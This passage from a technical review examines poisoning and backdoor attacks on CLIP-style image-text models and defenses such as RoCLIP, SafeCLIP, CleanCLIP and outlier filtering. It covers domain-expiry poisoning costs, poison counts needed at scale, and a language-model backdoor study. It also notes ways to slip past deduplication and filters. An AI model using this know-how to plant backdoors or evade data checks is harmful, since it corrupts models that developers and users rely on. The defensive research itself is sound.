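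CleanCLIP with its usual augmentations has not reduced BadCLIP's success rate to a negligible level in any of these tests. On the ResNet-50, PAR left that rate at 30.4% when tested by its own developers and at 2.5% when tested by Wang's group. Wang's group used twice as many clean pairs, but its model was 3 points less accurate.

### Attacks through the captions

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) refines the attacker's captions instead of the images. Earlier attacks used any caption that mentioned the wrong class, while this one selects and generates captions whose other details also fit that class. The attacker needs no knowledge of the target model or its training and uses a public CLIP model as a stand-in. The poison enters during pretraining on 1 million pairs from CC3M or YFCC, so this retest comes closest to the threat from web data.

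For targeted poisoning, Yao's group chose 24 images and gave each 35 false captions, 840 pairs in total (0.084%). They also planted text backdoors, in which the trigger is a rare word or a fixed sentence in a search query. A search for two dogs on a beach, with the trigger appended, then returns a picture of a boat. The table shows how often the targeted attacks succeeded and how often the first search result came from the attacker's class, on CC3M:

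| Attack | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, earlier method (mmPoison) | 62.5% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 45.8% |
| Targeted, ToxicTextCLIP | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| Trigger word, ToxicTextCLIP | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% | 90.7% |
| Trigger sentence, ToxicTextCLIP | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% | 86.6% |

Yao and colleagues write that their attack bypasses all three defenses. This is an exaggeration for SafeCLIP, which cut the trigger word's success by two thirds. Their reported 64.2% success rate for targeted attacks on SafeCLIP is also doubtful, because with 24 images, 15 successes give 62.5% and 16 give 66.7%. A rate of roughly that size is plausible, since on YFCC the attack succeeded against SafeCLIP for 13 of 24 images.

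The CleanCLIP column shows how repair affects targeted poisons, which the repair experiments did not show. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs reduced misclassified targets from 15 to 11 with the earlier captions and from 23 to 18 with the new ones. On YFCC it corrected only two targets in each case. CleanCLIP removes most noise-patch backdoors, but it left between about three quarters and nine tenths of the targeted poisons in place. This supports the suspicion that the model memorizes details of the one photo.

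The repair also hardly affected the trigger word, perhaps for the same reason as with structured image triggers. Nothing in CleanCLIP's text augmentation resembles a rare word added by the attacker.

It is less clear whether the tests were fair to the two pretraining defenses, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. Yao's group trained both for 10 epochs, whereas the developers used 24 for RoCLIP and 32 or 48 for SafeCLIP. Short training should favor the defenses by limiting memorization. But if SafeCLIP's warm-up counts towards the 10 epochs, only about four remained for the main phase, which left little time for the ranking of the pairs to improve. The description of the tests also omits RoCLIP's matching frequency, which made a large difference to accuracy in its developers' experiments.

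Even the earlier attack succeeded for 8 of 24 images against RoCLIP and 6 of 24 against SafeCLIP. For comparable attacks on 1 million pairs, the defenses' developers had reported 2 of 16 for RoCLIP and none for SafeCLIP. This is the second outside group, after Zhang's, that failed to reproduce the protection Yang and colleagues reported for RoCLIP. Unfavorable settings could explain each failure, but others who adopt the method might choose similar settings.

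These doubts don't affect the comparison between the two sets of captions, because both faced the same defenses. The new captions raised the number of successes against RoCLIP from 8 to 17. They also read more naturally than typical web captions, by a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text, so filters for odd wording would probably miss them.

### How well similarity separates false pairs

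SafeCLIP sorts pairs by the similarity between image and caption. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially, even when a fully trained CLIP model computes them. They used nine backdoors and a poison rate of 0.5%. The attacker adds triggers and writes false captions from templates that name the target class.

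Their own method, CASCADE, tries to find the poisoned pairs before training. It first predicts from each image what the vector of a fitting caption should look like, and it compares how well the predicted and the actual caption match the image. The q pairs with the largest differences become a reference set of presumed poison. For uncertain pairs, the program then asks only whether the caption resembles those in the reference set. If $\alpha_i$ is the average dissimilarity of reference caption i from the other reference captions, and α that of the candidate from the reference set, the candidate's p-value is

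$$
p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{1+q}
$$

If there are 99 reference captions and the candidate is less similar to the set than any of them, p is 0.01, and the program accepts the pair as clean at a threshold of 0.05. If 30 of the reference captions are at least as dissimilar as the candidate, p is 0.31, and the program treats the pair as poisoned.

Chen and colleagues report that a CASCADE threshold strict enough to catch every poisoned pair in CC3M also flagged 5.79% of the clean pairs, averaged over the attacks. At the same poison rate, when Yang's group filtered by similarity after one epoch, removing only three quarters of the false pairs also removed 95.8% of the clean ones. The two tests are not equivalent, because CASCADE starts from finished encoders, which the defender must trust, while Yang's filter used a model that was still training on the poisoned data. Setting the strict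 threshold also requires knowing where the last poisoned pair falls in the ranking, which a real defender does not know.

CASCADE's statistical guarantee limits the share of poisoned pairs that pass as clean to the chosen threshold, here 5%. The guarantee holds only if the reference set is a representative sample of the poisoned pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, thousands of similar false captions can fill that set. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, nearly all of the worst-matching pairs would be ordinary web mismatches, and the program would compare each candidate with those instead. An attacker who poisons several target images with captions from different classes would also weaken the cluster that the second step depends on.

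## What measurements of web datasets show about the threat

In all the attacks described so far, researchers planted the poison themselves. Measurements of real web datasets partly answer whether an outsider could insert as many false pairs. In 2022 and 2023, an outsider with a small budget could have bought control of enough images for many of these attacks. A search for attacks that had actually happened found none, but it could easily have missed a small one.

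### Datasets published as lists of links

Many large image-text datasets contain links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION (2023), a non-profit that publishes some of the largest, describes its more than 5.85 billion entries as links to content on the public web. CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion pairs, also provides links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that its users must download the images from the original websites. Maintainers publish links because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

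The captions are stored in the dataset's list of image links and stay fixed, but the owner of a website can replace an image at any time. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer saw one image and a later user downloads a different one. Domain names are also leased, so when a lease lapses, a new owner can register the name and decide what the old image links return.

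This attacker is weaker in one respect than the one Carlini and Terzis assumed, who could also write the captions. The attacker here has to use captions already in the list.

### The share of images on domains for sale

Carlini and colleagues counted a domain as expired if four DNS lookups, made from two places in May and August 2022, all found no record of it. They counted it as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. The table shows the results for five image-text datasets. The last column gives the buyable share as a number of images.

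| Dataset | Pairs | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Number of images, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

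Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images, would have cost $60 a year at July 2023 prices. The later paper *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues) puts the cost at $10 for 0.01% and $10,000 for 0.1%. The $10,000 figure looks too high for at least two datasets, since $1,000 was enough for 0.1% of COYO-700M and Conceptual 12M.

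These shares match or exceed many of the poison rates used in experiments. Carlini and Terzis planted backdoors with 300 pairs in 3 million (0.01%), and Bansal's group used 1,500 (0.05%). An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled more images in CC3M than either attack used. But some retests used a rate of 0.5%, which in LAION-400M would take about 2 million images. That is ten times the number $1,000 was certain to buy, and most of the images on expired domains. If the number of false pairs matters more than their share, however, even the $60 budget would buy more than enough.

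The comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's ability to poison a chosen class, because only images whose captions mention that class are useful for the attack. But it leaves out other routes, such as posting false pairs before anyone compiles the list or using a website that never expired.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. To find out how many still do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted at least 29 downloads of CC3M and 10 of LAION-400M per month. A company that keeps its own copy from the original crawl would not be exposed to this attack, but people who download a dataset as soon as it is released may still be. On the day COYO-700M came out, domains costing less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1% of its images, because its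 maintainers had taken almost a year to collect it.

### A test on 400 million pairs

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether an attack works when the attacker cannot change the captions and the dataset is over 100 times larger than CC3M. They chose ten ImageNet classes and one unrelated image for each. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they used each unrelated image to replace 1,000 images whose captions named the class and whose domains were for sale, which poisoned 0.00025% of the data per class. They then trained a vision transformer for 32 epochs.

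The model assigned 6 of the 10 target images to the attacker's class. With so few targets, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Another attack in the same training run was meant to make a safety filter based on the model flag 10 harmless images as unsafe, and it worked for 9.

This result is direct evidence that targeted poisoning can work on hundreds of millions of pairs. It does not cover backdoors, and the training run used none of the defenses discussed earlier. The poison also entered after LAION had filtered the data, so the result does not show whether a second round of filtering would have removed it.

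### Checksums and their cost

A maintainer can protect a list of links by publishing a checksum for each image. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes this short string from the file, and practically any change to the file produces a different string. The user's program recomputes the checksum after the download and discards the image if the result differs from the published one.

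After Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of the datasets they had studied, the maintainers of CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B published SHA-256 checksums. COYO-700M already had perceptual hashes, which stay the same under small changes to an image, but attackers can design images to match them. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the study had no checksums, but *WordScape* (2023), a collection of text documents from the web, adopted them, and its developers name poisoning as a reason.

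Publishing checksums helps only if users compare their downloaded images against them. Carlini and colleagues added this check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the check is off by default, and some of the images it rejects "are actually still good".

Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A strict checksum test would have discarded 62% of the available images, mostly because websites had harmlessly resized, cropped or recompressed them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same objection to checksums for LAION's two-billion-pair set. LAION made checksums optional for its 400-million-pair set, which Carlini and colleagues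 attribute to users who prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

The study's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The reply was that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Both points are fair, but the CC3M figures suggest that the checks were missing partly because they are expensive.

A checksum also shows only that an image has not changed since the maintainer recorded it. If an attacker posted a false image-text pair before the crawl, the image will still match its checksum. The attack on CLIP that Carlini and Terzis first described works this way, so training defenses are still needed even with checksums.

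### Deduplication and similarity filters

A false pair that is present during the crawl has to get through ordinary curation before it reaches any training defense. Maintainers remove duplicates and poorly captioned pairs to improve the data, which might also remove poison.

Whether deduplication removes poisons depends on what it compares. CommonPool's curators removed repeated link-text pairs and, later, images that also appear in standard test sets. Neither step checks for one image appearing under 1,000 different links with different captions, which is the pattern of a targeted poison. Comparing image files would find exact copies, but adding slight noise to each copy is enough to avoid detection. Backdoors use a different image in each pair, so removing duplicate images does little against them.

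Similarity filters are more promising because they compare image and caption. For the English part of LAION-5B, the curators kept only pairs that an existing CLIP model scored above 0.28 in cosine similarity. A deer photo captioned "a red truck" should score well below that, but a label-consistent backdoor should pass because its captions are true. A filter that runs before the list is published also can't check images that someone swaps in later.

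The available measurements of how well similarity separates false pairs are indirect. Huang and colleagues tested the sorting step of SafeCLIP, which ranks pairs by similarity after a short warm-up on the poisoned data itself. They trained on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that they could still download. To catch 95% of the poisoned pairs, the ranking also had to reject many clean ones:

| Attack | Poison rate | Poisoned pairs, roughly | Clean pairs rejected |
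|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 230 | 53% |
| Targeted | 0.01% | 230 | 60% |
| Blended | 0.1% | 2,300 | 74% |
| Label-consistent | 0.07% | 1,600 | 98% |

These losses would be unacceptable for a filter meant only to remove poison, but curators of web data often discard even more. DataComp-1B, a filtered version of CommonPool, keeps 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs, or 11%. If its filter ranked pairs as well as SafeCLIP's warm-up does, it would remove at least 95% of the false pairs in the first three rows. A fully trained CLIP model might do better, although Chen's group still found considerable overlap between clean and poisoned pairs with such a model. The remaining 5% can still matter, because up to 50 of 1,000 false captions for one image would survive. Users of a small dataset like CC3M can't spare nine tenths of it, so it may be a poor guide to how much poison survives in a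 strictly filtered web-scale dataset.

### Looking for outliers

Huang and colleagues propose a different filter, which removes images whose vectors lie unusually far from their neighbors. They first train a model on the untrusted data. This model gives images with the same trigger similar vectors, far from those of ordinary images. The filter then compares each image's vector with the other image vectors and the caption vectors in a random batch of 2,048 pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a triggered image is usually the only one of its kind in the batch, so even its nearest neighbors are far away.

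One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares this distance with the corresponding distances for the neighbors:

$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

Here $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbor, which can be an image or a caption, and $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its k nearest neighbors. Huang and colleagues set k to 16. If a triggered image is 0.9 from its 16th neighbor, and its neighbors are each 0.6 from theirs, the score is 1.5. An ordinary image scores about 1. A variant called DAO also adjusts for the number of dimensions in which the data varies locally.

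Removing the 10% of CC3M with the highest DAO scores and retraining cut the success rates of the patch attack, the label-consistent attack and targeted poisoning from at least 95% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy fell by less than 1 point. A color filter used as the trigger still worked 9.6% of the time, and a combination of three triggers with separate target classes worked 15% of the time.

Scoring CC3M takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, but that excludes training the first model, which took roughly 100 GPU-hours. A developer would have to train twice or find a first model that takes less compute to train. For a model trained on billions of pairs, this could be the main obstacle. Huang and colleagues also tested detection on Conceptual 12M and got similar results.

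### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also applied their method to CC3M without adding any poison and inspected the highest-scoring images. Some were placeholders with a message that the image was no longer available. The original captions remained in the dataset, so the same placeholder appeared with many unrelated captions. Dead links had accidentally mismatched images and captions, as split-view poisoning does deliberately, but without a common target class.

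Another group consisted of 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." They made up about 0.03% of the pairs that could still be downloaded, and there were more of them than the 300 pairs in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment. Huang and colleagues call the pictures an unintentional backdoor.

To test whether models had learned it, they started from one of the cake pictures and searched for a small pattern that moves any image's vector towards that caption. They then pasted the pattern onto ImageNet test images. It worked on 92.4% of the images with their own CC3M model and on 98.9% with OpenCLIP's public ResNet-50 model, which was trained on Conceptual 12M.

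A search of this kind can find an effective pattern even in a model without a backdoor. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated it twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The difference supports their interpretation, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the shark searches started from random pixels and the cake search started from a real picture. They also tested only the computed patterns, not the original cake photos. It seems safe to conclude that both models react unusually strongly to this kind of picture. It is less clear whether "backdoor" is the right word, since the captions are true and nobody intended the effect.

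The finding matters for defenses that assume clean data. CleanCLIP fine-tunes on 100,000 CC3M pairs presumed clean. A random sample of that size would contain about 35 of the cake pictures, and the 250,000 pairs that Singh's group used would contain about 87. Fine-tuning on these pictures should strengthen the link between picture and caption instead of weakening it.

The pretraining defenses would probably preserve it too. RoCLIP's pool of 20,000 captions would hold about seven copies of the cake caption, so RoCLIP could easily match a cake picture to one of them. SafeCLIP would tend to put the pairs in its safe set because image and caption match. This barely affects the published success rates, since those attacks targeted other classes. But a real attacker's label-consistent pairs could be in the supposedly clean data in the same way.

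### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one. Its new owner was a domain trader who returned an advertisement for every image request. Two other domains looked suspicious under an exact comparison of files, but their registrations had lapsed and their owners had not changed.

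Carlini and colleagues compared the original November 2021 release of LAION-400M with downloads from April and August 2022. They had only the CLIP vectors of the original images, so they counted an image as modified if its CLIP similarity to the original was below 0.99. This gave 175 million modified images in April and 183 million in August. The small increase after April suggests that many of the earlier differences had some cause other than websites gradually changing their images, perhaps a difference in how the programs processed them. Of the 5.6 million domains, 4.2 million had at least one modified image. Carlini and colleagues inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

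This makes a large, crude attack through expired domains unlikely in the period they examined. A small one could have gone unnoticed, because they inspected fewer than one in a thousand of the LAION domains and left out CC3M domains with ten images or fewer. The search also could not detect false pairs that were online before the crawl or that came from a website whose owner never changed.

Known attempts to influence training data have been easier to notice because the people behind them wanted attention, which someone planting a hidden trigger would want to avoid. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released, artists on the website ArtStation protested by uploading pictures with the words "NoAI". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes this as an attempt to taint future training data.

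Other harmful content has also stayed in large datasets for a long time. LAION-5B came out in 2022, but outside researchers did not report until the end of 2023 that it contained links to images of child abuse. LAION later removed 2,236 links using lists from partner organizations, according to The Decoder. These lists cover images that specialists had already identified. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that such a search cannot find unknown images, and that removing links from the published dataset does not remove them from copies people have already downloaded.

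No comparable list of poisoned images exists. The 798 cake pictures went unreported until 2025, seven years after the release of CC3M, although many groups had trained on it. A targeted poison can be far smaller, since three false pairs were sometimes enough in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. If someone had replaced three original images in CC3M with poisoned ones, the replacements would now be among the 1.8 million images that have changed since 2018.

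## Whether results on a few million pairs carry over to web scale

The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers report tests on at most 3 million pairs, and Verma's group tested CleanCLIP on models pretrained on up to 6 million. The original CLIP trained on 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B has more than 5 billion. Relying on these defenses at that scale therefore means extrapolating by a factor of roughly 70 to 2,000. The risk depends partly on whether an attack's strength scales with the number of poisoned pairs or with their share of the data.

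### Number against share

The same poison rate means very different amounts of work for the attacker at different scales:

| Dataset | Pairs at 0.0001% | Pairs at 0.01% | Poison rate of 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3 | 300 | 0.01% |
| 400 million | 400 | 40,000 | 0.000075% |
| 5 billion | 5,000 | 500,000 | 0.000006% |

A larger dataset offers some protection by itself if an attack must poison a fixed share of the pairs. But if a fixed number of poisoned pairs is enough, 300 would be as dangerous among 5 billion as among 3 million.

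Bansal and colleagues varied the two separately, using the patch backdoor:

| Poisoned pairs | All pairs | Poison rate | Success without defense | Success after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.3% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% | 3.7% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.9% | 7.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.9% | 10.9% |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 24.7% |

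With 1,500 poisoned pairs, the attack's success rate against undefended models stayed near 99% as the dataset grew sixfold. This is only weak evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters rather than their fraction of the dataset. The attack used so many more pairs than it needed that moderate dilution could hardly have lowered its success rate.

Carlini and Terzis tested numbers of poisoned pairs closer to the minimum. With 300 poisoned pairs, their backdoor z-score stayed level as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, the score was just as high for datasets of up to 1 million pairs but fell at 2 and 3 million. They infer that above some threshold number of poisoned pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. The result for 75 pairs suggests that this threshold rises with the size of the dataset.

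Their targeted attacks suggest the same thing. Three false pairs among 3 million worked 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million worked 20% of the time. If only the number of false pairs mattered, 15 should have worked more often than three. The two datasets also differ in ways other than size, and with 32 models each the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the larger number helped.

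When Yao and colleagues enlarged the dataset at a fixed poison rate, the success of their caption attacks rose quickly until there were enough poisoned pairs and then leveled off, which again fits a threshold. The number required also depended on caption quality. On CC3M, 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough to put an image of the attacker's class among the first ten search results more than 80% of the time. On the noisier YFCC data, the trigger sentence needed about 250. Counts from CC3M may therefore underestimate the number needed on noisier web data.

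### Why the number matters in small experiments

A rough calculation shows why the size of the dataset had so little effect, and why this could change in large runs. Suppose that M of n pairs are poisoned and that training makes E passes in batches of N. Training then takes nE/N steps. Each poisoned pair appears E times, and because the loss is an average over the batch, it supplies 1/N of the loss each time. The total weight of the poison, measured in whole training steps, is

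$$
W=M\cdot E\cdot\frac{1}{N}=\frac{ME}{N}
$$

The dataset size n cancels out. Both groups varied the amount of data but kept the number of passes and the batch size fixed, so W stayed the same too.

The formula also puts the patch results of the two groups in the right order, which the number of poisoned pairs alone does not:

| Source | Poisoned pairs | Passes | Batch size | W | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
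| Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 30 | 1,024 | 8.8 | 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 75 | 64 | 128 | 37.5 | 95% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 300 | 64 | 128 | 150 | 98% |

The three results cannot confirm the formula because they also differ in captions, patches and learning rates, but it is a useful guide for thinking about larger runs. With the original CLIP's batch size of 32,768 and 32 passes, 300 poisoned pairs would give a W of only 0.3, and reaching 8.8 would take 9,000. For a dataset of 400 million pairs, this extrapolation falls between the 300 poisoned pairs needed if the required number stays fixed and the 40,000 needed if the required share does.

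The calculation does not account for the learning rate, which developers often raise along with the batch size. It also does not account for the fact that clean pairs can undo the damage between two appearances of a false pair, which may be why 75 pairs had less effect in the larger datasets.

The LAION-400M test by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues is a partial check. In it, 1,000 false pairs per target (0.00025% of the data) worked for 6 of 10 images. Targeted poisoning therefore remains possible at hundreds of millions of pairs with far fewer than 40,000 false ones. Every target had the same number of false pairs, so the test does not show how few would have been enough.

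### A near-constant number in language models

The most systematic evidence on the number and share of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger phrase meant to make the model produce gibberish, then random tokens. They ran each condition three times, training 72 models in total.

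The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments. They continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack was similarly successful at poison rates from 0.1% to 5% once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. When they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

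This result may not apply directly to CLIP. The main experiment increased model size and the amount of data together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and the paper suggests that this may offset the dilution. The amount of data varied at a fixed model size only for the two smallest models, and then only fourfold. A developer who trains the same image encoder on 100 times more pairs does not get this offset.

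A poisoned document also gives the model more to learn from than a false image-text pair does. The model has to predict each of the 400 to 900 random tokens after the document's trigger, while a false pair provides a single match, whose effect depends on the other pairs in the batch.

Clean data may matter even more. The trigger phrase does not appear in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text does not directly contradict the poison. Similarly, adding clean images does not directly contradict a backdoor whose trigger patch appears on none of them. In targeted poisoning, however, a deer photo paired with truck captions competes with all the correctly captioned deer photos, and their number grows with the dataset. It therefore seems more plausible that a near-constant number of poisoned pairs is enough for CLIP backdoors than for targeted poisoning. This is an inference from how the attacks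 work, and the published web-scale attack on image-text data was targeted.

Souly's group did not test the defenses used for CLIP. In their closest experiment, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, which slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been spread over the batches, even though all versions had worked almost perfectly at first. Backdoors with the same success rate before a repair can therefore differ in how hard they are to remove.

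### Repair and sorting on more data

In the CleanCLIP experiments, the attack success rate after repair fell from 24.7% to 7.7% as the pretraining data grew from 500,000 to 3 million pairs. Part of this decline probably comes from a change in the weight of the unimodal loss, which the paper gives as 8 in one passage and as 1 in another. The paper also reports a rate of 14% for 500,000 pairs at a weight of 8, and its main results give 10.5% for 3 million pairs at a weight of 1. With the weight held constant, the rate therefore fell from 24.7% to 10.5% at a weight of 1 and from 14% to 7.7% at a weight of 8.

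Either way, the remaining success rate roughly halves. The number of poisoned pairs stayed the same, so repair seems to get easier as their share of the data falls, even though the undefended attack is no weaker. This may be because a model trained on more data has better general features to return to. The figures come from single runs over a sixfold range of dataset sizes, so projecting them to a dataset more than 100 times larger would be guesswork. The repair of the public model trained on 400 million pairs does not settle the question, because its backdoor was added by fine-tuning after pretraining.

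It is also unclear how much clean data a larger model needs. The default 100,000 pairs are 3.3% of CC3M. The same share of 400 million would be 13 million pairs known to be clean, which few users could supply. If the amount needed is a fixed number rather than a fixed share, 100,000 pairs might still be enough.

For SafeCLIP, Yang and colleagues compared three dataset sizes directly after the warm-up, at an initial poison rate of 0.05%. The last two columns convert their rates into pairs, again reading them as shares of the whole dataset:

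| All pairs | Data in the safe set | Remaining poison rate | Poisoned pairs in the safe set | Share of all poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.3% | 0.00176% | 2 | 3.5% |
| 1 million | 11.4% | 0.000375% | 4 | 0.8% |
| 3 million | 17.8% | 0.000606% | 18 | 1.2% |

The safe set grows with the dataset, which should help accuracy. Yang's group also concludes from the poison rates that SafeCLIP can protect pretraining on large datasets, but those rates improve only between 100,000 and 1 million pairs. From 1 to 3 million, the rate of poisoned pairs remaining in the safe set rises by about 60%. Much of that rise reflects the larger safe set, because poisoned pairs make up about 0.003% of it at both dataset sizes. The sorting thus seems to have stopped improving, and three measurements without repeats cannot show how well it would work on larger datasets.

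Even a low survival rate could let thousands of poisoned pairs into the safe set at web scale. If 1.2% of poisoned pairs also entered the first safe set in a dataset of 400 million pairs, an attacker with 1,000 false captions for one image would get about 12 of them in. At a poison rate of 0.05%, the dataset would contain 200,000 poisoned pairs, and about 2,400 would enter the first safe set. These extrapolations cover only the first sorting, and later rankings may remove many of these pairs.

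Outlier filtering could benefit from scale. The filter in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* works best when a random batch contains no other images similar to the triggered one. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, a batch of 2,048 contains on average about one poisoned pair if the dataset has 3 million pairs, but only 0.008 if it has 400 million. If the number of poisoned images stays the same, they should therefore be at least as easy to detect in the larger dataset, provided that the first model has learned the trigger. However, a web-scale dataset also contains many more harmless outliers, which the filter may also flag.

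### Methods that count in epochs

Small experiments make many passes over their data. RoCLIP usually trains for 24 epochs and SafeCLIP for 48, while Bansal's models trained for 64. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP also schedule their steps by epoch. RoCLIP does its matching in every second or third epoch, and SafeCLIP begins with five epochs of unimodal warm-up and later grows its safe set by 1% of the data per epoch.

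The LAION-400M attack run made 32 passes, so the model processed 12.8 billion pairs in total, counting repeats. A developer who spends the same amount of training on a larger dataset makes fewer passes. The table is a calculation for that fixed budget, not a survey of actual training runs. Its last column adds SafeCLIP's low-rate pass to the five warm-up epochs:

| Dataset | Passes within the budget | Cost of SafeCLIP's six preliminary passes |
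|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 32 | 19% of the budget |
| 1.4 billion (DataComp-1B) | 9 | 66% |
| 5 billion | 2.6 | 234% |
| 12.8 billion (CommonPool) | 1 | 600% |

The warm-up looks feasible at 400 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis reported training times that work out to 750,000 to 900,000 pairs per GPU-hour. At that speed, a six-pass warm-up over 400 million pairs would take roughly 2,700 to 3,200 GPU-hours, and 32 passes of ordinary training would take about 14,000 to 17,000. These are linear extrapolations for a ResNet-50 on the GPUs used in that study. Newer hardware would be faster, but larger encoders would need more computation.

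At several billion pairs, the preliminary passes would take more compute than the training itself. But the warm-up may not need full passes over the data. Five epochs on CC3M amount to 15 million pairs, less than 4% of one pass over 400 million. If the image and text encoders mainly need a sufficient number of examples, a warm-up on a random sample of 15 million pairs might be enough, and would take about 20 GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues expect that no dataset will need more than five warm-up epochs, but they did not test less than one epoch.

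The low-rate pass could cause more trouble at web scale. It must teach the model to connect images and captions without teaching it the false pairs, and in the developers' ablation a second such pass let in more poisoned pairs. At the same batch size, one pass over 400 million pairs has 133 times as many steps as one over 3 million. The model still sees each false pair only once, but it has many more steps in which to learn how captions relate to images in general. Experiments on small datasets do not show whether the number of steps or the number of times each pair is repeated determines when the sorting fails.

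With few passes, the safe set would also grow little. If it started at 18% of the data, it would reach about 21% after three passes and 27% after nine. On the 1 million pairs, it took 64 passes to reach 80%. SafeCLIP could rank the pairs several times within one pass, or add more of them to the safe set each time, but Yang and colleagues warn that faster growth raises the risk of poisoning. A small safe set may be acceptable at this scale, since 18% of 400 million is 72 million pairs, but SafeCLIP would then work mostly as a data filter.

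RoCLIP would not match any captions in a single-pass run, because its published procedure begins with ordinary epochs. A developer could alternate between ordinary and matching batches instead, but that version of the method is untested. The caption pool also needs adjusting, because the 20,000 captions used for 1 million pairs are fewer than one CLIP batch of 32,768. If the pool stays at 2% of the data, it grows to 8 million captions at 400 million pairs, and a matching epoch requires 160,000 times as many comparisons.

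Fewer passes might also weaken the attack, because the model would see each false pair less often. But the targeted attack by Yao and colleagues reached a 50% success rate by the second epoch, with 35 captions per image among 1 million pairs, so a short schedule does not remove the need for a defense. CleanCLIP does not depend on repeated passes, because it never returns to the pretraining data.

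### How little sixteen targets prove

Much of the evidence on targeted poisoning consists of zero successes among 16 target images. Suppose that an attack on a defended model really succeeds with probability p for each image. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is $(1-p)^{16}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$
(1-p)^{16}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 0.17
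$$

A measured rate of 0% on 16 targets is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. One success among the 16 raises the upper limit to 26%, and two raise it to 34%. An experiment needs 59 targets without a success to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Small differences between defenses are equally uncertain. Attacks succeeded on two of 16 targets when RoCLIP matched captions every third epoch, and on none when it did so every second epoch. If the two settings were equally good, both successes would still occur with the every-third-epoch setting about a quarter of the time by chance.

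The formula also assumes that the 16 attempts are independent, but all the targets share one training run. A different random start could have produced a weaker safe set and exposed many of the targets at once. SafeCLIP's zeros on four datasets add up to 64 failed attempts, which would lower the limit to just under 5%. But one of those datasets is part of another, and the same target images may have been used in several of them.

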